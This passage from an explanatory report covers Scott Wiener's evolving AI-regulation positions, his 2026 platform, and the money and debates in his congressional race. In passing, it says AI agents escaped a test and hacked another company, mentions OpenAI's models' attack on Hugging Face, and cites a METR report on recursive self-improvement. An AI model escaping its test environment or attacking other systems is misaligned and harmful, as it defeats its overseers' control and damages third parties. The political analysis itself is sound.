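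His views changed most in November 2026. Hours after his election victory, MIT Technology Review interviewed him for *Nancy Pelosi's replacement is ready to regulate AI*. He cited a report that METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's hack, had published the day before, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Many people took the report as evidence that Anthropic had achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI meaningfully contributes to its own advancement. Wiener called it "very concerning." According to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), he also said "We need to slow this down" and warned that society could "sleepwalk into a disaster."

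The fear is that as AI does more of the work of building the next model, each generation will arrive faster than the last, leaving people less time to test it or notice problems. Wiener already knew of the idea in 2023, when Katja Grace endorsed his outline and predicted that AI development might accelerate itself.

*Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he went further on December 3, 2026, saying that "we are running out of time" and that the country could not take a year or two to work out what to do. He also called self-improving AI "the definition of loss of control." That is too strong, because self-improvement makes losing control more likely but is not the same thing. AI can speed up research while people still decide what to train and when to stop, and a model that "meaningfully contributes" to its successor may only be writing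 code that engineers check.

Wiener had good reasons to be more alarmed than in 2024. Since then, AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked another company. His political circumstances had also changed. As a state senator, he needed a signature from a governor with close ties to the technology industry, and he was trying to calm founders in his own district. He made his most alarming statements after he had won his seat, so they weren't meant to win the election. He does want a place on a House select committee on AI if Democrats create one, which gives him some reason to sound urgent. Because he never gave a p(doom), nobody can say how far his estimate has moved.

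### Does he trust companies to regulate themselves?

Wiener has never trusted the AI industry to regulate itself, though he used to say so more gently. In February 2024 he told Albergotti that "self-regulation doesn't always work" and that clear standards would help the labs know what the state expected. After the veto of SB 1047 that September, his office quoted him calling the labs' commitments "admirable" but unenforceable. By September 2025 he was saying that the public should not trust the industry to regulate itself at all. He said he wasn't attacking anyone's character. "This is capitalism," he said, which can create enormous prosperity but also do harm without sensible rules. He was also upset to see technology executives dining with President Trump at the White House.

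Wiener has also cited the labs' promises as evidence that his demands are practical. In August 2024, Frazier asked how a developer could prove that its model would never cause a catastrophe. Wiener replied that SB 1047 required only reasonable assurance, and that the labs had already promised, at the White House and at a summit in Seoul, to do this kind of testing.

This is a good answer to a company that advertises its safety tests and then tells legislators such tests are impossible, but it doesn't show that the tests work. When Frazier asked how the developer of an open-source model could give reasonable assurance about a bad actor abroad, Wiener said he was "not a technologist" and referred him to technologists.

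### The May 2026 platform

*Scott Wiener's Tech Platform*, published by his campaign, calls for a federal regulator for AI safety and security under civilian control. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to federal authorities, much as SB 53 requires in California. They would also have to publish their complete "model specs," which usually means documents describing how a model should behave.

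Developers could redact trade secrets, but the regulator could read the redacted text. This fixes a weakness Wiener had already seen in SB 53. In October 2025 he told Frazier and colleagues that some companies might abuse that law by redacting everything.

He then writes that "transparency is not enough" and proposes stronger measures, most of which resemble something in SB 1047:

| Platform, May 2026 | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
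|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety standards | Reasonable care, and no release at an unreasonable risk | Almost none |
| Independent third parties verify compliance | Yearly audits | None |
| "Steep fines" for breaking the standards | A share of the model's computing cost, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Courts can stop development after repeated, willful violations | Court orders over any violation | None |
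| A federal safety regulator | A state board with limited powers | None, though companies report to an emergency agency |

Wiener reserves the power to stop development for labs that repeatedly and deliberately break the standards, and any halt would end once they complied.

He doesn't say what the minimum standards would be or how large a fine would count as steep. He also doesn't answer Anthropic's earlier objection that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. He presumably expects the regulator to work that out, and he proposes more federal money for safety research and competitive pay for government experts. That would help, though a new agency would need time to hire them.

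### Jobs and taxes

Much of the platform addresses issues other than catastrophes, such as job loss. Wiener wants to expand unemployment insurance quickly, as an emergency step in case AI puts many people out of work. He also argues that the risk of mass job loss is a reason to adopt Medicare for All, a public health insurance program for everyone, because many Americans lose their coverage when they lose their jobs. He would pay for programs for displaced workers by taxing AI labs and other companies that make large profits from AI.

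This answers a complaint from the left. *Wiener wants to regulate AI* (2024), published by the San Francisco news site 48 Hills, accused him of ignoring the half a million Californians who drive for a living and of refusing even to talk about taxing the industry's profits. He had mentioned displaced workers in his 2023 outline but left them out of SB 1047. By October 2025 he was telling Frazier and colleagues that AI could destroy jobs faster than any earlier technology. Mukherjee reported that he also argued that only the federal government has the tools to cushion the job losses. The federal government has more money, but California taxes corporations too, so his argument doesn't fully explain why he waited.

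The tax would be hard to design. Wiener's example is a drug company that earns unprecedented profits by using AI to create scores of new medicines. Someone would have to decide how much of that profit came from AI and how much from the company's chemists, which would get harder as more companies used AI for everything. The example is also odd for a politician who often talks about AI curing diseases, since the tax would fall on a company using AI to develop treatments.

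Other parts of the platform also show his enthusiasm for AI. He wants Congress to use AI to monitor the executive branch, and he wants faster approvals for data centers that run on clean energy. But data centers would have to pay for the strain they put on the grid, so that households don't pay "one dime more" for electricity or water. He also promises to oppose illegal surveillance by the executive branch and to seek penalties for harmful deepfakes.

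### Was SB 53 a change of mind?

Wiener's shift from SB 1047 to SB 53 was mostly a concession. When he explained it in October 2025, he described SB 1047 as a liability law and said, "That didn't fly," but he didn't say that liability had been a bad idea. Within eight months he was asking for standards and outside checks again, and in November 2026 he also asked for a kill switch, another part of SB 1047 that SB 53 had left out.

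He did seem to think SB 53 was worth having, though he may still have wanted a stronger law. He predicted good compliance, and he agreed with Alan Rozenshtein, Frazier's co-host, that embarrassment would keep most labs from admitting they had no safety policy.

Liability is the exception, since Wiener lists it in his platform as a feature of SB 1047 but not among his proposals. He may have concluded that it can't pass, or he may care more about preventing harm than about making companies pay for it afterward. The second explanation fits his behavior in 2024. According to The Nation (2024), he liked most of Anthropic's suggestions that summer but was reluctant to give up enforcement that could begin before a disaster.

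Much of what Wiener has asked for since the election goes beyond SB 1047, so it can't be explained as a concession. In 2024 he rejected even a licensing requirement. He now wants to block self-improving AI until strong safeguards exist, and perhaps permanently. He also wants to cap the computing power used for research, development and training, and to steer computing toward consumer products and safety research. SB 1047 would have let a company train a model of any size if it took precautions, so he has changed his mind on this point.

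For an example of a strong regulator, Wiener pointed MIT Technology Review to legislation by Ro Khanna, a Silicon Valley congressman who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047. He probably meant the Human Control Over AI Act. That bill would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026). *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes the ban as a temporary part of a broader plan to regulate the industry. Wiener spent much of 2024 denying that his own bill would send founders to prison. He hasn't necessarily endorsed Khanna's penalties, but he is now comfortable citing a much tougher approach.

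### Why he wants states to keep their power

Wiener has always said that Congress should regulate AI. In early 2024 he said he would love "one unified, federal law," according to KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*. In August 2024 he told Frazier that Congress could pass an AI safety law in one year or five and override California's. In 2026 he told Mission Local that in an ideal world there would be federal standards for AI, data privacy and social media.

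Wiener objects when the federal government tries to block state AI laws without passing its own. The House approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected 99–1, and in December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order aimed at a uniform national policy. Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing and tell the states to do nothing too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. He also worries that Congress could pass a weak law and use it to override stronger state laws.

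His housing laws make this position awkward. SB 79 stops cities from limiting buildings more strictly than the state allows, and the industry wants Congress to stop states from regulating AI more strictly than Washington does. Wiener can reply that SB 79 replaced local limits with state rules, while the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws offered nothing in their place. That difference is real, but it would disappear if Congress passed a serious AI law.

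In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that he opposes broad preemption because states serve as laboratories where legislators can try out ideas. That reason would still apply even if such a law passed. But a suburb could make the same argument about its zoning, and he has never accepted it in that case.

In an October 2025 interview, Frazier pointed out that Californians resent it when other states try to apply their abortion laws across state lines, yet Wiener was happy for SB 53 to have national effects. Wiener answered that setting rules for companies that do business in California is very different from trying to imprison someone in another state. He added that protecting people from chemical weapons is good and jailing someone for helping with an abortion is bad. Most of his constituents would agree with the second point, but whether a law is good is a separate question from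 how far a state's power should reach.

Rozenshtein then refined the objection. He thought states should decide how data centers affect their electricity supply, or how landlords and employers use AI. But how OpenAI or Anthropic builds its next model affects people in Minnesota as much as people in California, and he saw the companies' location as something of an accident. He asked whether this wasn't a matter for Congress.

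Wiener and Rozenshtein mostly agreed about the law. Both thought California could regulate companies that do business there as long as Congress hadn't overridden it. Andreessen Horowitz has suggested that some California bills might violate the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits how far states can burden interstate trade even when Congress hasn't acted. Wiener allowed that "maybe" states would lack power at some point, and Rozenshtein was skeptical that the doctrine would stop laws like SB 53.

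Wiener largely conceded the policy question. He agreed that a functioning federal government would be better and that 50 different sets of rules would not be ideal, and he suggested that states coordinate. But he said he didn't expect federal action soon, given Congress's record on technology even when Democrats were in charge.

Rozenshtein's objection is hard for Wiener to dismiss because it is close to his own complaint that zoning hurts people who can't vote in the city. Most frontier model users can't vote in California either. Wiener's best answer is that the larger government has to actually regulate. People in other states also get some protection from a California safety law, whereas someone priced out of a suburb gets nothing from its height limits.

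In January, Wiener will join Congress, which he has for years called paralyzed on technology. He told MIT Technology Review that he was only "cautiously optimistic," partly because any bill has to get past Trump, who has called the fear of an AI catastrophe a "hoax." Pho (2026) points out in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick* that the new Democratic majority appears ready to regulate AI, but that it is unclear how much influence a first-term member will have. Wiener wants Congress to act within its first 100 days.

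## What part did AI play in his election to Congress?

AI brought Wiener a lot of outside money and, in the last two months of the race, a lot of attention. The issue probably decided few votes, because his opponent, city supervisor Connie Chan, also wanted to regulate the industry.

### The primary

Wiener entered the race for Nancy Pelosi's House seat in October 2025, the month after Newsom signed SB 53. He planned to run whether or not Pelosi sought another term, according to Politico's *Benioff backtracked. Is San Francisco ready to forget?* (2025). She announced in November that she would retire. NOTUS's *The Race to Replace Nancy Pelosi Could Be All About Tech Regulation* reported that consumer groups hoped her successor would be tougher on technology companies.

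Eight Democrats, two Republicans and an independent ran in the primary on June 2, 2026 (Ballotpedia, *Scott Wiener (D) and Connie Chan (D) advanced from the top-two primary*, 2026). In California, the top two finishers advance to the November election, regardless of party. Wiener had 41.3 percent of the early count and Connie Chan had 28.6 percent (KTVU, *Live 2026 election results*, 2026). Saikat Chakrabarti, a wealthy progressive, came third with nearly 15 percent (Rodríguez, *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District*, 2026).

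McMenamin (2026) reported that Pelosi endorsed Chan in May. Pelosi had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but AI is unlikely to explain her choice, since Chan later attacked Wiener for being too close to AI companies.

### How Chan differed from him on AI

AI became much more prominent in September. Pho (2026) reported in *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* that both campaigns' canvassers had to prepare for harder questions at the door after a public outburst by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, set off alarm about AI companies "gambling with our lives." By the first debate, on October 1, AI had become a central issue "overnight," Gilman (2026) wrote in *AI was the hot new topic at San Francisco’s first congressional debate*.

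At that debate, both candidates rejected President Trump's recent suggestion that AI companies could regulate themselves, and mostly argued about who would be tougher on the industry. Miller (2026) reported in *Two progressives, one congressional seat* that Wiener cited SB 53 and said several states had "copied and pasted" it. Wiener also accused Chan of playing "armchair quarterback" and never having "lifted a finger for AI safety regulation."

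Chan responded by citing a 2024 San Francisco law that bans landlords from using AI to set rents. Aaron Peskin, her former boss and a longtime critic of Wiener's housing laws, wrote it, and by August 2026 the city had not enforced it against anyone. Her example still showed a difference in emphasis, since it concerned an everyday cost to tenants, while Wiener's AI safety bills concern catastrophes.

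Wiener clearly had the stronger record, but writing the first law doesn't prove it is strict enough. Six weeks before the debate, state officials had said SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report its models' attack on Hugging Face. Wiener could fairly reply that he had wanted a stronger law. According to Miller, Newsom had by then adopted many of the ideas in the bill he had vetoed.

Chan's main argument was that Wiener was beholden to the industry. She repeated it at the second debate in mid-October, when a large donation to his side was prominent in the news, according to Zhou (2026) in *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*. The candidates also argued on stage about the San Francisco Public Press's reporting on AI. In the outlet's own account, *Our AI Reporting Reached the Congressional Candidate Debates*, Stoll (2026) complained that the facts "got lost in the exchange."

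Wiener's campaign had already drawn criticism for its own use of AI. In August it launched a parody chatbot that posed as Chan, with the slogan "Let's do nothing together," according to Barmann (2026), in *Scott Wiener Campaign Launches Connie Chan AI Chatbot*. 48 Hills' *Wiener’s racist, sexist Anthropic AI chatbot attacks Chan* (2026) pointed out that the campaign had built it with Anthropic's Claude. Wiener took it down within days, after critics told him to apologize, according to Waldron (2026), in *‘Apologize and take it down’*. His platform promised penalties for harmful deepfakes, so inventing statements for an opponent was an odd way for him to campaign, even though an obvious parody is different from a harmful deepfake.

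### Where the money came from

Wiener's own campaign had raised $5.7 million by late October, more than twice as much as Chan's, according to *The Astroturf Network’s Choice*, which linked to his federal filings. The Phoenix Project, a local advocacy group that opposes him, published it.

In this race, federal law limited a person to giving a candidate $3,500 per election. Donors who want to give more can fund a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but can't give money to a candidate. The biggest super PAC supporting Wiener was Abundant Future. It grew out of the Abundance Network, which a founder of California YIMBY helped start.

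Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, became the largest known donor to the super PAC Abundant Future. Legis1 reported that the nonprofit gave $500,000 during the primary. On October 13, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026) cited Punchbowl News in reporting that the nonprofit had put in another $3 million. The Phoenix Project says this money also went to Abundant Future. Citation Needed, a project that tracks election spending by the technology, AI and crypto industries, lists what the super PAC spent in the general election up to late October.

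| Money | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action's gift during the primary | $500,000 | Legis1 |
| Abundant Future's spending against Chakrabarti | More than $800,000 | The Phoenix Project |
| Public First Action's gift in October | $3 million | Zhou |
| Abundant Future's spending for Wiener, general election | $1,262,314 | Citation Needed |
| Abundant Future's spending against Chan, general election | $919,065 | Citation Needed |

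Some coverage described the $3 million as a gift to Wiener's campaign, which could not legally have accepted it. But the distinction between a super PAC and a campaign matters less than it used to. A second super PAC, Families for an Affordable SF, openly planned its door-to-door work with his campaign and shared some staff with it, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scott Wiener’s super PAC is a dark-money mess*. A 2024 rule change allows this.

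The October gift was probably larger than everything Chan's campaign had raised, which was under $2.9 million, less than half of Wiener's $5.7 million. An outside committee also supported Chan in the primary. 48 Hills wrote that all of the committee's money came from labor unions, but Mission Local had reported in May that pro-Israel groups were also involved.

Abundant Future's other donors came mostly from technology. The Phoenix Project lists $200,000 from the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, $100,000 from the investor Michael Moritz, $35,000 from Yelp's chief executive, Jeremy Stoppelman, and $25,000 from Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator. Tan had campaigned against SB 1047, so he presumably didn't donate because of Wiener's AI bills. Stoppelman had supported Wiener's transit housing bill in 2018, so some of these donors seem to have kept backing Wiener over housing despite the fight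 over AI.

### Did the industry try to stop him?

Leading the Future, the main committee that wants lighter AI regulation, apparently spent nothing on Wiener's race. It planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), and had joined nearly 30 races by late June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Citation Needed lists no spending by the committee or its affiliates in Wiener's district, although two affiliates, Think Big and American Mission, supported candidates elsewhere in California.

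The group had good reasons to stay out. Defeating Wiener in November would have elected Chan, who was promising to be tougher on AI companies than Wiener. The group had also just spent heavily against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote a similar AI safety law. Bores lost his congressional primary in June, but The Information reported that the attacks had turned a quiet race into national news. Attacking Wiener, who had also written an AI safety law, would have risked the same publicity.

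### A donor he regulates

Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action on February 12, 2026. In its statement, Anthropic (2026) warned that people could misuse AI and that AI systems could act outside their users' control. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to an affiliated super PAC in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Anthropic, which is subject to Wiener's SB 53, therefore partly funded the group that helped elect him.

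Public First Action had other large donors besides Anthropic. The group said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's February gift was about a quarter of that. The law doesn't require the group to name its donors, and Citation Needed notes that the others aren't public. Voters therefore couldn't learn who else was involved, which is uncomfortable for Wiener, who made his name on disclosure laws.

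During the primary, Chakrabarti said that Wiener had met with AI lobbyists, weakened his bill until it was "practically meaningless," and was now getting his reward, according to New India Abroad. The Phoenix Project called SB 53 "nothing more than a slap on the wrist."

Wiener replied that the group backed him because he was the first American legislator to get an AI law passed, Newsroom America reported. His claim is too broad, since Colorado passed a law on discrimination by AI systems in 2024. He was the first to pass a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models, which is the kind of law the group cares about.

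Anthropic's donation to Public First Action can't have caused SB 53, because the law already existed. Wiener had worked on AI since 2023, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 months before it donated anything to the group. A politician can still write a law in the hope of future support, but Newsom's veto of the stronger SB 1047 gave Wiener a more obvious reason to weaken SB 53.

Chakrabarti's theory also does not easily explain why a group that wants stricter rules would reward someone for loosening them. OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against SB 1047 and stood to gain more from a weak law, yet Citation Needed lists only $24,700 in direct contributions from four such companies or their executives.

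It is harder to tell whether Wiener's views have moved toward Anthropic's. In a later statement about its donations, Anthropic wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent evaluation, civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block dangerous models. Wiener had called for much the same in his platform in May. The match could mean that Anthropic looks for candidates who already agree with it, or that Wiener listens to his donors.

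His demands since the election are better evidence of his independence. He has asked for a ban on self-improving AI and a cap on computing power for research, which would restrict Anthropic at least as much as its rivals, given METR's report. But he made those demands after the money had helped him win. House members run every two years, so he will soon have to consider whether Public First Action will support him again.

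### Did AI move votes?

Wiener was already far ahead in June, before OpenAI's hack became public and before the September alarm. The race then tightened, but the primary results explain much of that without AI. Chan and Chakrabarti together had about 44 percent, slightly more than Wiener. If the same people had voted again, then to win, Wiener would have needed about three in ten of those who had chosen neither him nor Chan, and Chan would have needed about seven in ten.

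The candidates also differed little on AI. Voters who wanted strict rules could choose Wiener for his record or Chan because she owed the industry less, while those who wanted light regulation had no candidate.

Housing divided the candidates more clearly. The suggested prompts in the Wiener campaign's chatbot included "Blocking Housing" and "Derailing Public Transit," so his staff apparently thought these issues would hurt Chan. The candidates also argued about labor and Israel. Israel had been an issue in the primary too, when Chakrabarti ran to Wiener's left on it, according to The Jerusalem Post.

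A University of Southern California poll, which The Phoenix Project cited in late October, showed a close race. It also found that only 6 percent of California voters had a "very favorable" opinion of the state's big technology companies, while a quarter had a "very unfavorable" one. Half wanted a moratorium on data centers. So AI may have lost Wiener some votes because of his donors and won him others because of his record. But the figures are for the whole state, and they don't show that anyone chose a candidate for either reason.

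Election observers disagree about how much AI matters to voters. Cooper Teboe, a Democratic strategist in California, told The Information that AI was now "a litmus test." Fortune (2026) concluded in June that AI companies had gotten "very little in return" for their spending across 35 elections. By then AI groups on both sides had spent more than $50 million nationwide.

The money may not have moved many votes either. Before the primary, Chakrabarti's campaign had $5.18 million, Wiener's had $3.43 million and Chan's had $389,000, according to CalMatters (2026), yet Chakrabarti finished well behind Chan. But advertising can matter more in a close two-person race like the one in November. *Connie Chan concedes in congressional race to replace Pelosi* (Lopez, 2026) reports that Chan conceded the day after the November 3 election because she no longer saw a path to victory. In a race that close,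 $3 million from a group that cares about AI may have helped Wiener more than anything he said about AI.

### What a new member can do

Wiener will join a party that is already preparing a series of AI bills, according to *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026). Members of Congress had become more willing to regulate AI even before the election, though McDaniel (2026) warned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that a law might take a while. Wiener had hoped for decisive action before the end of 2026 but has accepted that it probably won't happen by then. He is now aiming for the first 100 days of the next Congress, which end in mid-April.

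He will have much less control over his bills than he had in Sacramento. There he could introduce a bill, negotiate amendments himself and expect a vote in committee. In the House, party leaders and committee chairs decide which bills advance, and they usually give the most important ones to senior members.

Wiener hopes to join a select committee on AI that the House would first have to vote to create. The Speaker would appoint its members. Select committees usually investigate and make recommendations but can't send bills to the floor. That could still suit Wiener, because a committee with subpoena power could demand the kind of incident reports that SB 53 lets companies keep from the public.

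He could also try to get his ideas into other people's bills, as happened with parts of his failed housing proposals. Any AI law will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, so its supporters may try to attach it to something Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defense bill. Trump vetoed that bill in 2020, and Congress overrode him. But the defense bill usually passes in December, eight months after Wiener's deadline.
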